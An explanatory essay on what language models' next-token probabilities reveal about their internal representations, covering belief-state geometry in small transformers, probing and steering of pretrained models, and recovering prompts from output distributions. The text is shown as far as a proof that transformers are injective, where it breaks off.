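# What next-token probabilities in language models reveal about internal representations of context

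## What is a next-token probability, and what counts as representing the context?

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and calculates the probability that each word or word fragment in its vocabulary comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT use these models to write replies by picking a likely continuation, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. Researchers also use the probabilities to study what a model infers from a text. Suppose that in a story David puts some wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is out. If a model then gives "garage" a higher probability than "fridge" as the next word after "David thinks the wine is in the", it may have inferred David's belief, which the story never states.

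To judge whether that conclusion is right, we need to know how a language model produces the probability and what it would mean for the model to represent something about a text.

### From a sentence to a probability

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, illustrate the design with the prompt "New Orleans is in". The model first splits the prompt into tokens, the units it reads and predicts. Tokens are often shorter than words, but for simplicity we can treat each of these four words as one token. The context is all the tokens so far. The model then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers fixed during training, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at a given layer and token position is called a hidden state.

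Each layer changes the hidden states by adding to them, in two steps that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out in detail. In the attention step, the layer takes the hidden states at the current position and all earlier ones, computes a weight for each, and adds a weighted mixture to the current state. This is how the position of "in" picks up information about "New" and "Orleans". A feed-forward network then processes each position separately and adds its own output:

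hidden state after layer n = hidden state after layer n − 1 + attention update + feed-forward update

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones, and the prediction depends only on the final hidden state at the last position. Anything in the context that affects the prediction must therefore reach that vector.

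The unembedding, a matrix with one column for each token in the vocabulary, does the rest. Multiplying the final hidden state by this matrix (after a rescaling step) yields one raw score per token, the logit. A vocabulary is usually far larger than a hidden state is wide, 49,152 tokens against 4,096 numbers in one model trained by Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, so the logits can only ever occupy a space with as many dimensions as the hidden state has. The softmax function then turns the logits, written z, into probabilities:

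pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes them add up to one, which gives the next-token distribution. A decent model assigns "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a very low one.

### Surprisal and log-odds

Imagine a vocabulary of only three tokens, with invented logits for the word after "New Orleans is in":

| Token | Logit | Probability | Surprisal (bits) |
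|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana | 5 | 0.876 | 0.19 |
| Texas | 3 | 0.119 | 3.08 |
| banana | 0 | 0.006 | 7.41 |

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a token's probability, here to base 2. It is close to zero when the probability is close to 1 and grows as the probability falls. Psycholinguists have long used it to predict how much effort people need to read a word.

Log-odds compare two candidates. For "Louisiana" against "Texas" they are log₂(0.876 / 0.119), or about 2.89 bits, which equals the difference between the two surprisals. A positive value favours the first word, a negative value favours the second, and zero means a tie. Adding ten to every logit in the table would leave the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits matter, as *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) points out. Log-odds are such a difference. Here the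 logits differ by 5 − 3 = 2, which becomes 2.89 when converted from natural logarithms to base 2. Geometrically, log-odds measure how far the final hidden state points in the direction that separates the two words' columns in the unembedding.

The log-odds ignore the rest of the vocabulary, which is convenient but can mislead. They would still be 2.89 if "Louisiana" had a probability of 0.876 *per cent* and "Texas" 0.119 per cent, with nearly all the remaining probability on "the". The log-odds can therefore clearly favour one word over another even when the model gives both a low probability. When a word spans several tokens, the log probabilities of its tokens must be added up before the comparison, as Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) did in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, where they ran stories like David's through 41 models.

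### Base models and post-trained models

A model learns its probabilities in stages. During pre-training, it receives the opening of a passage, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters slightly to raise the probability it assigns to the token that actually came next. A vast number of these adjustments produces a base model. Most models that people chat with have gone through further training, called post-training. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model generates several answers to the same prompt, people rate them, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more probable.

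Base and post-trained models compute next-token probabilities in the same way, but the probabilities mean different things. A base model's probability estimates how a text like this one continues, whoever wrote it. Given a forum thread full of health rumours, the model may well treat another rumour as the most likely next post. A post-trained model's probability describes what the assistant tends to write, which depends partly on what the raters liked. Given the same thread, it may favour a correction.

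### Decoded, represented, used

A hidden state is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that nobody can interpret by eye. Researchers therefore train a probe, a small separate classifier, to predict some property of the text from hidden states. The philosopher Cameron Yetman gives the example of a probe that uses a translation model's hidden states alone to classify the input as English or French (*Representation in large language models*, 2025). If the probe succeeds, the language of the input can be decoded from those states.

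Decoding information from a hidden state is a weak result. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) treats a high score on such a test as evidence that the information is available, but not of how much it shapes the hidden state. The probe may also infer the answer itself. A vector that only stored the words of the wine story would contain everything needed to work out David's belief, and a powerful enough probe could do the rest. Researchers therefore prefer small, usually linear probes. Yetman compares the situation to a scavenger hunt, where a child's success with the clues shows that other people could follow them, but a clever person's success does not.

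Saying that a vector *represents* a property is a stronger claim. The information has to be about that property, not something that happens to accompany it, and in a form that later layers could read. Yetman discusses an experiment by Levinstein and Herrmann on the model LLaMA that illustrates this distinction. Their probes separated true sentences from false ones with between 72% and 97% accuracy, but did much worse on negated versions of the same sentences, in some cases worse than guessing. The probes had apparently detected something that accompanied truth only in the first set of sentences.

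A further claim is that the model *uses* the representation when it predicts. To test this, researchers change the hidden state and check whether the output changes. The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe could identify whether each square was "mine", "yours" or "empty". They then flipped one square in the model's representation of the board by adding a vector to the residual stream, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. If the predictions had stayed the same, the result would have been harder to interpret, because a network can hold the same information in two places, and changing only one may not affect the output.

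Some philosophers define representation more strictly. For Yetman, an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. His example is a printed map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink available at the factory but does not represent it, because nobody uses that information to navigate. Some disagreements over whether a model "represents" its context depend on whether the speaker is using the word in this stricter sense.

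### Three senses of "belief"

The literature uses "belief" for at least three things, which causes similar trouble. All of them can occur in one ordinary chat. Suppose a user types, "My mum is convinced antibiotics will clear up her cold. How do I talk her out of it?"

The message does not mention where the user lives, but "mum" makes Britain more likely than the United States. The user's country is a latent variable, something unwritten that affects how the text continues. A probability distribution over such variables given the context so far is a *belief state*. A model with a belief state might put most of the weight on Britain and some on Australia, and would shift that weight as more tokens came in. The belief state could show in the output as a higher probability for "GP" than for "physician". Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) give the term an exact meaning in *Transformers Represent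 Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained small transformers on artificial sequences whose hidden source they knew, and could decode the correct belief states from the residual stream with linear regression. They did not test whether the models used these belief states to update on new tokens.

The mother's opinion of antibiotics is an *attributed belief*, meaning a belief that the model predicts a person in the text holds. A model that tracks this belief should give a high probability to "help" after "Your mum thinks antibiotics will".

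The model's *credence* that antibiotics cure colds is its own degree of confidence in that claim, if it has one. Here the credence should be close to zero, even though the model attributes the belief to the mother. Whether models have credences at all is unsettled. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, think it at least plausible that they do, but warn that current techniques for measuring credences may not track them even if they exist.

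The next-token distribution is a distribution over tokens, so a probability of 0.9 for "help" is not 90% confidence in any medical claim. Even if a model were perfectly calibrated, so that tokens given a probability of 0.9 turned up nine times in ten, that calibration would apply only to which token comes next.

### Two readings of the same number

The wine story comes from test passages that Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) used in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* to study how models interpret a character's beliefs. Their measure is log₂(p(start) / p(end)), where "start" is the garage and "end" is the fridge. It should be positive if David was out when Marta moved the wine, and negative in a matching version where David knows about the move.

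If a model gets both right, it may have inferred a hidden situation, including who was where, who saw what, and therefore what David must believe. Or it may have learned which words go together and relied on a surface cue, a feature of the wording that predicts the answer without any model of the situation. Both could produce the same probability. Models that work quite differently can produce similar outputs. *Surprisal is Not a Theory* (Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues, 2026) compared the small models GPT-2 and Pythia-160M on human sentence-completion data. Their final probabilities correlated at 0.92, but the two models built them up across their layers in visibly different ways.

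The word-association reading has considerable support. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined over 1,400 snapshots of models during training, the largest with 12 billion parameters. Three things could explain up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities that these models gave to words in ordinary sentences: how common the word is, how often it follows the few words just before it, and how similar it is in meaning to the rest of the sentence. But that result is for ordinary sentences, whereas the two versions of the wine story end in the same words. Michaelov and colleagues counted sequences of at most five words, so their counts are the same for both versions and can't explain any change in the sign of a model's log-odds between them.

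*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) also gives evidence against the crudest form of the idea. The researchers trained small models from scratch on transcripts of conversations with children, and gave every word two unrelated tokens, one for descriptions of the scene and one for speech. The surprisal of the spoken "book" was lower when the scene description contained a book than when it contained something else, such as a toy. Simple counts of which tokens occur together did not fully explain the difference. So the models were doing more than repeating a token already in the context, although linking a word to an object in the scene is much simpler than working out what David did or did not see.

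Changing the wording while keeping the situation the same distinguishes the two readings more clearly. Suppose the last sentence becomes "David goes to get the wine from the". David's belief hasn't changed, so if the model has inferred the situation, the log-odds should still favour the garage by a similar margin. If it relies on "thinks", they should shift and might change sign. A second test keeps the final sentence and changes only whether David knows about the move. The log-odds should then change sign if the model has inferred the situation, but change very little if it relies on an association with the final words.

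The first test is less clean in practice. Rivière and colleagues found that, before post-training, the two Olmo 2 models that did best were above chance on the false-belief stories when the last sentence contained "thinks" and below chance when it did not. Post-training markedly improved the larger model on the version without "thinks". This pattern suggests that the models rely on the word as a cue, but Trott and colleagues found that people are also more likely to attribute a false belief when they read "thinks", and the size of that effect is well within the range of the models. This makes some sense, because a writer who says that David *thinks* the wine is in a certain place is often hinting that he is wrong. A modest shift with the wording is therefore compatible with a sound grasp of the story. Below-chance performance is harder to explain this way, since nothing about going to get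 the wine suggests that David knows it is in the fridge.

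## Why would predicting the next token require a model of something hidden?

Nobody can list all the hidden facts that shape ordinary English, so it is hard to say what a perfect reader of the wine story would infer, or how close a language model comes. Researchers avoid this problem by designing a small source of tokens themselves. Because they know its rules, they can calculate exactly what a perfect predictor would believe about the source after each token. They can then train a transformer on the tokens and look for those beliefs in its hidden states.

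### Predicting a source that nobody can see

Researchers usually choose a hidden Markov model as the source. It is always in one of several states. At each step it emits a token and either moves to another state or stays put, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. A reader sees the tokens but not the states. We call the states *source states*, because "hidden state" already means a vector inside the neural network.

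Shai and colleagues give a simple example, the zero-one-random process. It emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. It has three source states: Z, in which it is about to emit the fixed 0; O, in which it is about to emit the fixed 1; and R, in which it is about to emit the random bit. Someone who starts reading partway through does not know which state the source is in. The best they can do is keep a belief state, here three probabilities, and update it with Bayes' rule after every token:

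new belief = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)**1**)

- η is the current belief state, a row of probabilities with one entry per source state.
- x is the token that has just arrived.
- T(x) is a matrix, with one such matrix for each token in the vocabulary. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that a source in state i emits x and moves to state j.
- **1** is a column of ones. Multiplying by it adds up the entries of ηT(x), so the division makes the new probabilities sum to one.

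The denominator is also the probability the reader gave to x just before seeing it. The next-token probability is therefore a single number calculated from the whole belief state.

With no context, all three source states are equally likely, so η = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for Z, O and R. Suppose the first token is a 1. State O always emits a 1 and moves to R, which adds 1/3 to the entry for R. State R emits a 1 half the time and moves to Z, which adds 1/6 to the entry for Z. State Z never emits a 1, so it adds nothing. This gives ηT(1) = (1/6, 0, 1/3), and dividing by the sum of the entries, 1/2, gives the new belief (1/3, 0, 2/3). If a 0 comes next, the same steps give (1/3, 1/3, 0) before the division and (1/2, 1/2, 0) after it.

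Ray, Riechers and Shai (2026), in *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition*, work through the same process and find that a reader can only ever reach seven belief states:

| Tokens seen | Belief (Z, O, R) | Probability that the next token is 1 | Probability that the token after next is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
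| 10 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 01 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 00 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 11 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |

The next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1 with no context, after "10", and after "01", so the log-odds are zero in all three cases. But the reader's knowledge of the source differs greatly between them. After "01", the reader knows exactly where the source is, because a random 0 would have been followed by another 0. The next token must be the random bit, and the one after it must be 0. After "10", the reader can't tell whether the 0 was fixed or random, and the token after next is a 1 three times in four. Different belief states can therefore give the same next-token probabilities, which limits what anyone can infer about a model from a single prediction.

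### What a predictor has to remember

Suppose a predictor remembers only its next-token probabilities. After both "10" and "01", it would remember one half for each token. If the same token then arrived in both cases, it would have to make the same prediction for the token after that, even though in the "01" case that token is certain to be 0. So training on the next token alone still rewards a model for keeping information that doesn't change its next-token prediction, because that information helps it predict later tokens.

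*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) states the general rule that a predictor can treat two contexts as the same, without ever losing accuracy, only if every possible continuation of any length has the same probability after both. The paper calls a group of such contexts a predictive state. For a source like zero-one-random, tracking the predictive state is equivalent to tracking the belief state.

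Infinitely many hidden Markov models can produce exactly the same text, so the text alone can't show which one produced it. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) recounts how reinforcement learning researchers arrived at a similar idea, defining a state by what it predicts rather than by an assumed hidden cause. Learning to predict text therefore only encourages a model to track hidden facts that affect the text. Working out whether David saw Marta move the wine helps with prediction because it affects what he does and says later, but working out the colour of the garage door doesn't help if the colour never affects a word.

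This argument doesn't prove that language models *must* contain belief states, for two reasons. First, a predictor with unlimited memory could store the right probabilities for every possible context in a table. The table would be far too large for real text, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens already allows 125 trillion three-token contexts. But it is feasible for very small artificial languages, so success on them doesn't by itself prove that a network has inferred anything.

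The other gap is that the argument applies most directly to recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry all their information about earlier tokens forward in a single vector. If that vector loses a distinction between two contexts, the network can't recover it. A transformer can use attention to read from earlier positions, so it could in principle recompute what it needs at every step. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the implication for transformers is much less obvious, and they treat it as a hypothesis, which they then tested.

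### Belief states in small transformers

In Zero-one-random, the reader needs at most three tokens to identify the source's state. For their main test, Shai and colleagues used a process called Mess3, in which the reader never becomes certain. It has three source states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step the source keeps its state with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves to one of the other two. It then emits the token that matches its new state with probability 0.85, and each of the other tokens with probability 0.075. After a single A, the belief state is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If a B follows, the update rule gives roughly (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). The source has probably moved to the second state, but the B may well be a token that doesn't match the source's state.

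Three probabilities that sum to one can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one source state. Every token moves the point, and in Mess3 it can land in infinitely many places. Plotting the belief states for all possible contexts gives a fractal of triangles within triangles, because the update for each token squeezes the whole triangle into a smaller, distorted copy of itself, and the next update does the same to that copy.

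This is a demanding prediction, because a neural network is unlikely to contain this particular pattern by accident. The researchers trained a four-layer transformer with a 64-dimensional residual stream to predict the next Mess3 token, then fitted a linear regression from the final residual stream to the correct belief state for each context. The fractal appeared in a two-dimensional plane of the 64-dimensional space, although the network had never received any information about source states or triangles.

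A regression with 64 inputs is so flexible that it might have produced the fractal whatever the network had learned. Several controls make this unlikely. A regression fitted on 20% of the data still produced the fractal on the other 80%. Shuffling the belief states, so that each hidden state was paired with the belief for some other context, made the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, and became more accurate as the model's predictions improved.

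In Mess3, however, belief states and next-token probabilities are closely tied, so a network that represented only those probabilities would produce much the same picture. The researchers therefore also used a process called Random-Random-XOR (RRXOR). It emits two random bits, then a 1 if they differ or a 0 if they match, and starts again. No single token helps to predict any other single token, so a model that only learned which pairs of tokens go together would do no better than chance. RRXOR has 36 belief states, and many of them share the same next-token probabilities.

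The researchers measured how far apart the network placed each pair of belief states. Distances between the correct belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in these measurements (R² = 0.95), but distances between next-token probabilities accounted for only 31%. The comparison somewhat favours belief states, because the researchers took these measurements in a projection fitted to belief states. Still, no projection could have separated the 36 states if the network had kept only its next-token probabilities.

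They found this structure only when they combined the residual streams of all the layers. Even the final layer didn't contain it on its own. The final layer's hidden state only has to produce the next-token probabilities, so distinctions that don't affect those probabilities can disappear before that point. Researchers who examine only the last hidden state, or only the output, could miss much of what a model has computed.

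The mathematics does not require a network to store belief states in a form that a linear regression can read. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-set weights that predicts RRXOR perfectly but does not represent the belief states linearly. Trained transformers do represent them linearly, but this is an empirical finding about training.

### How attention approximates the update

The update rule processes one token at a time and computes each new belief from the previous one, whereas attention processes all the earlier tokens in parallel. In a progress report, Simplex (2025), the research group where Shai and Riechers work, describes this conflict as a "deep tension". In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) analyzed the internals of a single-layer transformer to see how it handles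 this conflict.

They found that attention computes something simpler than the full update. It starts from the belief that a reader would hold before seeing any tokens, and each earlier token then adds its own separate correction:

approximate belief = starting belief + sum of corrections, one for each token seen

Each correction is the shift that the token would justify if it were the only one seen. In Mess3, the corrections fade with distance because the source may have changed state since the token appeared. In one version, each further step back multiplies the correction by 0.55. Adding the corrections ignores how tokens combine, so the hidden states after the attention step form a fractal that differs from the correct one. The feed-forward network then reshapes it, and the final hidden states closely match the correct beliefs.

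Piotrowski and colleagues could use the theory to predict the attention weights and the vectors that attention moves between positions. This partly answers a question the 2024 experiments left open, which is whether a network computes its belief states by anything like Bayesian updating. The very small network in this study does so approximately for this one process. A large model with dozens of layers may well do something different.

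### Text from many sources

Each process described so far has a single source, but language models learn from text with a vast number of sources, such as novels, manuals, forum posts, and transcripts. Mathematicians call such data *nonergodic*, which means that no single sequence, however long, shows all the statistics of the collection. A predictor therefore has to work out both which source it is reading and what state that source is in.

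Ray and colleagues illustrate the first task with two biased coins. Someone picks a coin in secret and flips it repeatedly. If coin A lands heads with probability a, coin B with probability b, and the two are equally likely at the start, then after h heads and t tails:

P(coin A) = aʰ(1 − a)ᵗ / [aʰ(1 − a)ᵗ + bʰ(1 − b)ᵗ]

Suppose a is 3/4 and b is 1/4. After two heads and one tail, the probability of coin A is 3/4. The probability that the next flip is heads is a weighted average of the two coins, 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4, or 0.625, which is neither coin's bias. The prediction reflects the reader's uncertainty about which coin it is, but anyone who saw only the 0.625 could not tell whether it came from that uncertainty or from near-certainty about a single coin that lands heads five times in eight.

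Inferring the source from the context could explain in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt without any change to its parameters. Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021 that in-context learning is implicit Bayesian inference. If the training data come from many different sources or "concepts", a model that predicts them well has to infer which one is behind the current prompt, and a few examples of a task are evidence of which one it is.

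Riechers and colleagues tested this picture by training transformers on sequences of flips from a bag of many coins with different biases. The transformers' behavior matched some odd predictions of the theory. For instance, when a trained network is given the flips of a fair coin, its predictions get worse at first, because the first few heads or tails suggest a biased coin. Averaged over a very large bag of coins, the avoidable part of the uncertainty halves each time the context doubles.

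Another of their experiments shows how hard it can be to tell this kind of inference from a simpler mechanism. Some of the training sequences mentioned only "Mr. Wonka" and others only "Mr. Dursley", mixed in with filler words. After one name had appeared, the transformers assigned high probability to the same name after the next "Mr." An induction head, a well-known mechanism in transformers, could produce this result, because it finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. Copying works well here and requires no general representation of the book, so the predictions don't show that the transformers had inferred which book the text came from.

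Ray and colleagues removed that shortcut. They combined two versions of Mess3 that use the same three tokens and differ only in their probabilities, so no single token reveals which version produced the sequence. The correct belief state assigns probabilities to six source states, three for each version, so it varies in five dimensions, while the next-token probabilities vary in only two. A linear regression recovered the full belief states from the trained network's residual stream with an R² of about 0.985 on new sequences.

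The same regression on an untrained network reached 0.45, presumably because even random weights preserve some of the recent tokens. The gap between the two scores is better evidence than the higher score alone. Ray and colleagues add that the pattern is clearest when the network starts training with unusually small weights, and that a network could store the same information in other ways.

### A pretrained model that reads numbers

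All these networks were trained only on the artificial process. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in Llama-3.2-1B, a small base model from Meta trained on ordinary text. They gave it long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, or bell curve, for example with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. The mean and standard deviation are the latent variables. The model has a separate token for every number from 0 to 999, so its next-token probabilities can be plotted as a curve and compared with the bell curve that produced the list.

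After about 100 numbers, the two curves matched closely, and better than the evidence warranted, because 100 draws from such a wide distribution are too uneven to form a bell curve. The researchers infer that the model had a prior favoring normal distributions, presumably from its training.

The hidden states showed the same order as the outputs. When the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700, the hidden states moved along a smooth curve, and when they varied the standard deviation, along another. Mathematicians call such shapes manifolds. Because the curve for the mean bends, no single direction in the space corresponds to "a higher mean". A probe that separated lists with means of 300 and 350 worked less well the further the means were from those values.

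The researchers then changed the source partway through a list, so that the first 1,000 numbers had a mean of 300 and the rest had a mean of 700. The mean of the model's predictions quickly moved to 700. The spread of the predictions widened at first, as if the model had become less certain about what it was reading, and took about 300 tokens to return to normal.

The model adapted far faster than the simplest Bayesian reader would. A reader who assumed that the source never changes would average all the numbers so far, and 300 numbers after the switch would still expect a mean of about 392. The model's faster adaptation makes sense if it allows for a source that can change. When the source switched back and forth repeatedly, the model adapted faster each time. So the result supports some form of inference about the source, but whether we call it optimal depends on which assumptions we attribute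 to the model.

Finally, the researchers took hidden states from lists with a mean of 300 and tried to move them so that the model would predict numbers around 500. The usual method, called linear steering, adds a vector that points from the average hidden state for one condition towards the average for another. Moving halfway from 300 to 700 in a straight line shifted the predictions to about 500 but also made them much more spread out. When the researchers followed the curve instead, the mean shifted and the spread stayed close to 100.

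This is good evidence that the curve matters for the output. But the researchers made this change at the last layer, just before the unembedding. An intervention there can show how the model encodes a prediction, but not how earlier layers arrived at it. Unlike RRXOR, the number task also doesn't test whether the model keeps information that its current prediction leaves out, because the mean and spread are visible in the next-token probabilities themselves.

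### From artificial sources to ordinary language

In principle the theory already covers English, because any collection of token sequences can be treated as the output of a hidden Markov model if we allow infinitely many source states. But describing English this way doesn't identify its latent variables.

A more practical problem is the size of the belief state. A text may depend on its language, its genre, its author's mood and where each character is standing, and the number of combinations quickly exceeds the number of dimensions in any residual stream, so a model would have to compress its belief state. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) studied a natural way to do this by tracking each variable separately.

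The researchers combined five independent processes, each with a three-dimensional latent state, so that every token reflected all five. A belief state over their combinations would vary in 242 dimensions (3⁵ − 1), but five separate belief states need only ten, two for each process. The trained transformer used about eleven. Even when the researchers replaced a fifth of the tokens with random ones, so that tracking the processes separately no longer gave the best predictions, the network still ended up close to separate tracking. This makes it more plausible that a large model could track many latent variables at once, though nobody has shown that the finding carries over to large models. Each process's belief state corresponds exactly to that process's next-token probabilities, so the experiment adds no evidence that models represent anything beyond the next token.

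Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, came closer to real language by adding a known latent variable to ordinary-looking text. A language model, the teacher, wrote the text while Jerpelea added one of eight vectors, arranged in a ring, to its residual stream at each token. The active vector stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbours, which formed a hidden Markov model with eight source states. Each token carried only about a tenth of a bit of evidence about which vector was active. Jerpelea then trained a smaller transformer, the student, on the text alone.

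A linear regression from the student's hidden states recovered the correct belief states with an R² of 0.49. It identified the active vector 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for a perfect observer with full knowledge of the teacher. So the student picked up a faint latent variable mixed in with everything else that shapes a text.

It is less clear how much of this is belief updating. Jerpelea trained another student on text in which the active vector could jump to any of the other seven, and tested it on the original text. This student reached an R² of 0.41, although it had no chance to learn the ring. Most of the first student's score therefore seems to come from recognising the traces of each vector, and only the small remainder from knowing how the variable moves. Consistent with this, the two students were indistinguishable in the part of each text before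 the first switch, where knowing the ring doesn't help. Jerpelea did not intervene on the student's hidden states, so the results don't establish that the student used them to predict.

Planting a variable in language-like text shows that a transformer can find it, but not which variables a model tracks in text that people wrote. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) studied a plausible candidate, the emotional tone of a story. After each sentence, they asked a model to rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was, and averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probabilities the model gave them. Linear probes could predict these averages from the model's hidden states at the end of the sentence, before any question about emotions. The distances between the six emotions in the ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with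 the distances in the hidden states. Steering the hidden states towards an emotion moved the ratings in that direction.

The hidden states evidently contain information about the tone of the story that the model can use when asked. But unlike Mess3, the story has no correct belief state to compare them with. The probes learned to predict the model's own answers, so their success shows that its hidden states agree with its outputs, not that either follows Bayes' rule. The model also gave its ratings in reply to a direct question, and it may have used information that it uses little when continuing the story.

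*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B, a pretrained Google model, for triangles and similar shapes like those in the toy experiments. It made no assumption about which variables the model tracks. The search used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks hidden states into thousands of simpler features. Grouping features that seemed to belong together produced 13 candidates.

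A triangle can appear without representing a belief state, for example when three features each respond to a different type of text. Levinson therefore tested whether a point's position in the shape predicted the next-token probabilities better than any single feature did. Five of the 13 candidate groups passed on at least one of two sets of examples, while none of three randomly assembled groups did. Steering was less conclusive because the random groups often scored as well as the candidates.

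Only one candidate did well on both tests. Its corners seemed to correspond to writing in the first, second and third person, the sort of variable that a predictor of English ought to track. But it passed only for points near the corners and failed in the middle of the triangle, where the model would be uncertain between the options and a belief state should be most useful. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary. Confirming it would require a set of ordinary text examples labelled with their true latent variables, which does not yet exist.

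## What can be worked out about the inside of a model from its outputs alone?

The experiments so far relied on access to a model's hidden states. Researchers often use only the outputs, either because a company keeps the rest private or because they want a method that works for any model. The zero-one-random process showed one limit of this approach, since a predictor can be in very different situations and still give the same next-token probabilities. But that process has only two tokens, so a single number describes each prediction. A language model's prediction contains tens of thousands of numbers, which carry far more information about the context than is needed to choose the next word.

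### How much of a text survives in one prediction

In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested how much of a hidden prompt they could recover from only the next-token distribution a language model produced for it. They trained a separate, smaller language model on about 2.3 million instructions, each paired with the distribution from Llama-2 7B, Meta's base model. The smaller model recovered 27% of unseen instructions word for word from their distributions.

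The smaller model succeeded partly because it had learned what instructions usually look like and could fill in gaps. It did worse on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, recovering 10.5% of a set of coding requests and 6.3% of a set of chatbot conversations. Even so, it could not have recovered whole prompts word for word unless the distribution contained a lot of information about them.

Much of this information is in the probabilities of very unlikely tokens. The researchers took 100 passages from Wikipedia and replaced one word near the start of each with a synonym. They then compared the model's predictions for the two versions at increasing distances from the change, using two measures. One was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution, p, differs from another, q:

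KL(p, q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The KL divergence weights each token by its probability, so a token whose probability doubles from one in a million to two in a million contributes only about a millionth of a bit. The other measure was the number of binary digits that differed between the two distributions at 16-bit precision, which gives rare tokens as much weight as common ones. At positions far from the synonym, the KL divergence fell towards zero, but many of the digits still differed. Any slight disturbance would change some digits, so the digit count alone doesn't prove that these differences are meaningful. The recovered prompts are better evidence that they are.

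The unembedding explains why a distribution contains so much. Take the invented logits from the first section, 5 for "Louisiana", 3 for "Texas" and 0 for "banana", and suppose they came from a hidden state of only two numbers, h₁ and h₂. If the unembedding's columns for the three words are (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), then:

2h₁ + h₂ = 5

h₁ + h₂ = 3

The hidden state must therefore be (2, 1). We don't need the logits to find it, because the log-odds of "Louisiana" and "Texas" against "banana" give the same two equations. Someone who doesn't know the columns can't solve the equations, but still has the pair (5, 3), which is a linear transformation of the hidden state.

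*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) proves that a full next-token distribution contains all the information in the final hidden state if the columns of the model's output matrix are varied enough. It can't contain more, because the model computes the distribution from that state alone.

Nazir and colleagues also found that adding predictions from later in a reply makes prompts much easier to recover. Using one distribution from Llama 2 Chat, a post-trained model, their method recovered 24% of prompts exactly. Using the distributions from up to 64 steps of the model's reply, it recovered 51%. For a set of coding prompts, the figure rose from 3% to 60%. They suggest that some parts of a prompt may not show up in the distributions until the model uses them later in the reply. Replies can also quote the prompt,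 which would make recovery easier but is a less interesting explanation.

None of this shows that the model interpreted the prompt, since a photograph of the page would also let someone recover every word. In the wine story, recovering the text from the probabilities would prove that the model had kept the sentence in which Marta moves the wine, but not that it had inferred what David believes.

### Different prompts leave different hidden states

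The model has almost certainly lost none of the prompts, even though only 27% were recovered. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues prove in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that transformers are injective with probability one, meaning that no two different prompts give a transformer the same final hidden state at the last token.

The proof treats the model's parameters as the variables and holds the two prompts fixed:

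1. Consider the squared distance between the two prompts' hidden states. A transformer uses only smooth operations such as multiplication and exponentials, so this distance is a very well-behaved (real-analytic) function of the parameters.
2. A function of this kind is either zero everywhere or zero only on a vanishingly thin set, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. The distance isn't zero everywhere, because it is easy to choose parameters that separate the prompts. For example, an attention head can copy the first token that differs between them to the last position.
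3. Training starts from random parameters, and a random point has no chance of landing exactly on a curve. Gradient descent moves and stretches the space of parameters but doesn't flatten any region of it onto the thin set, so training preserves the result.

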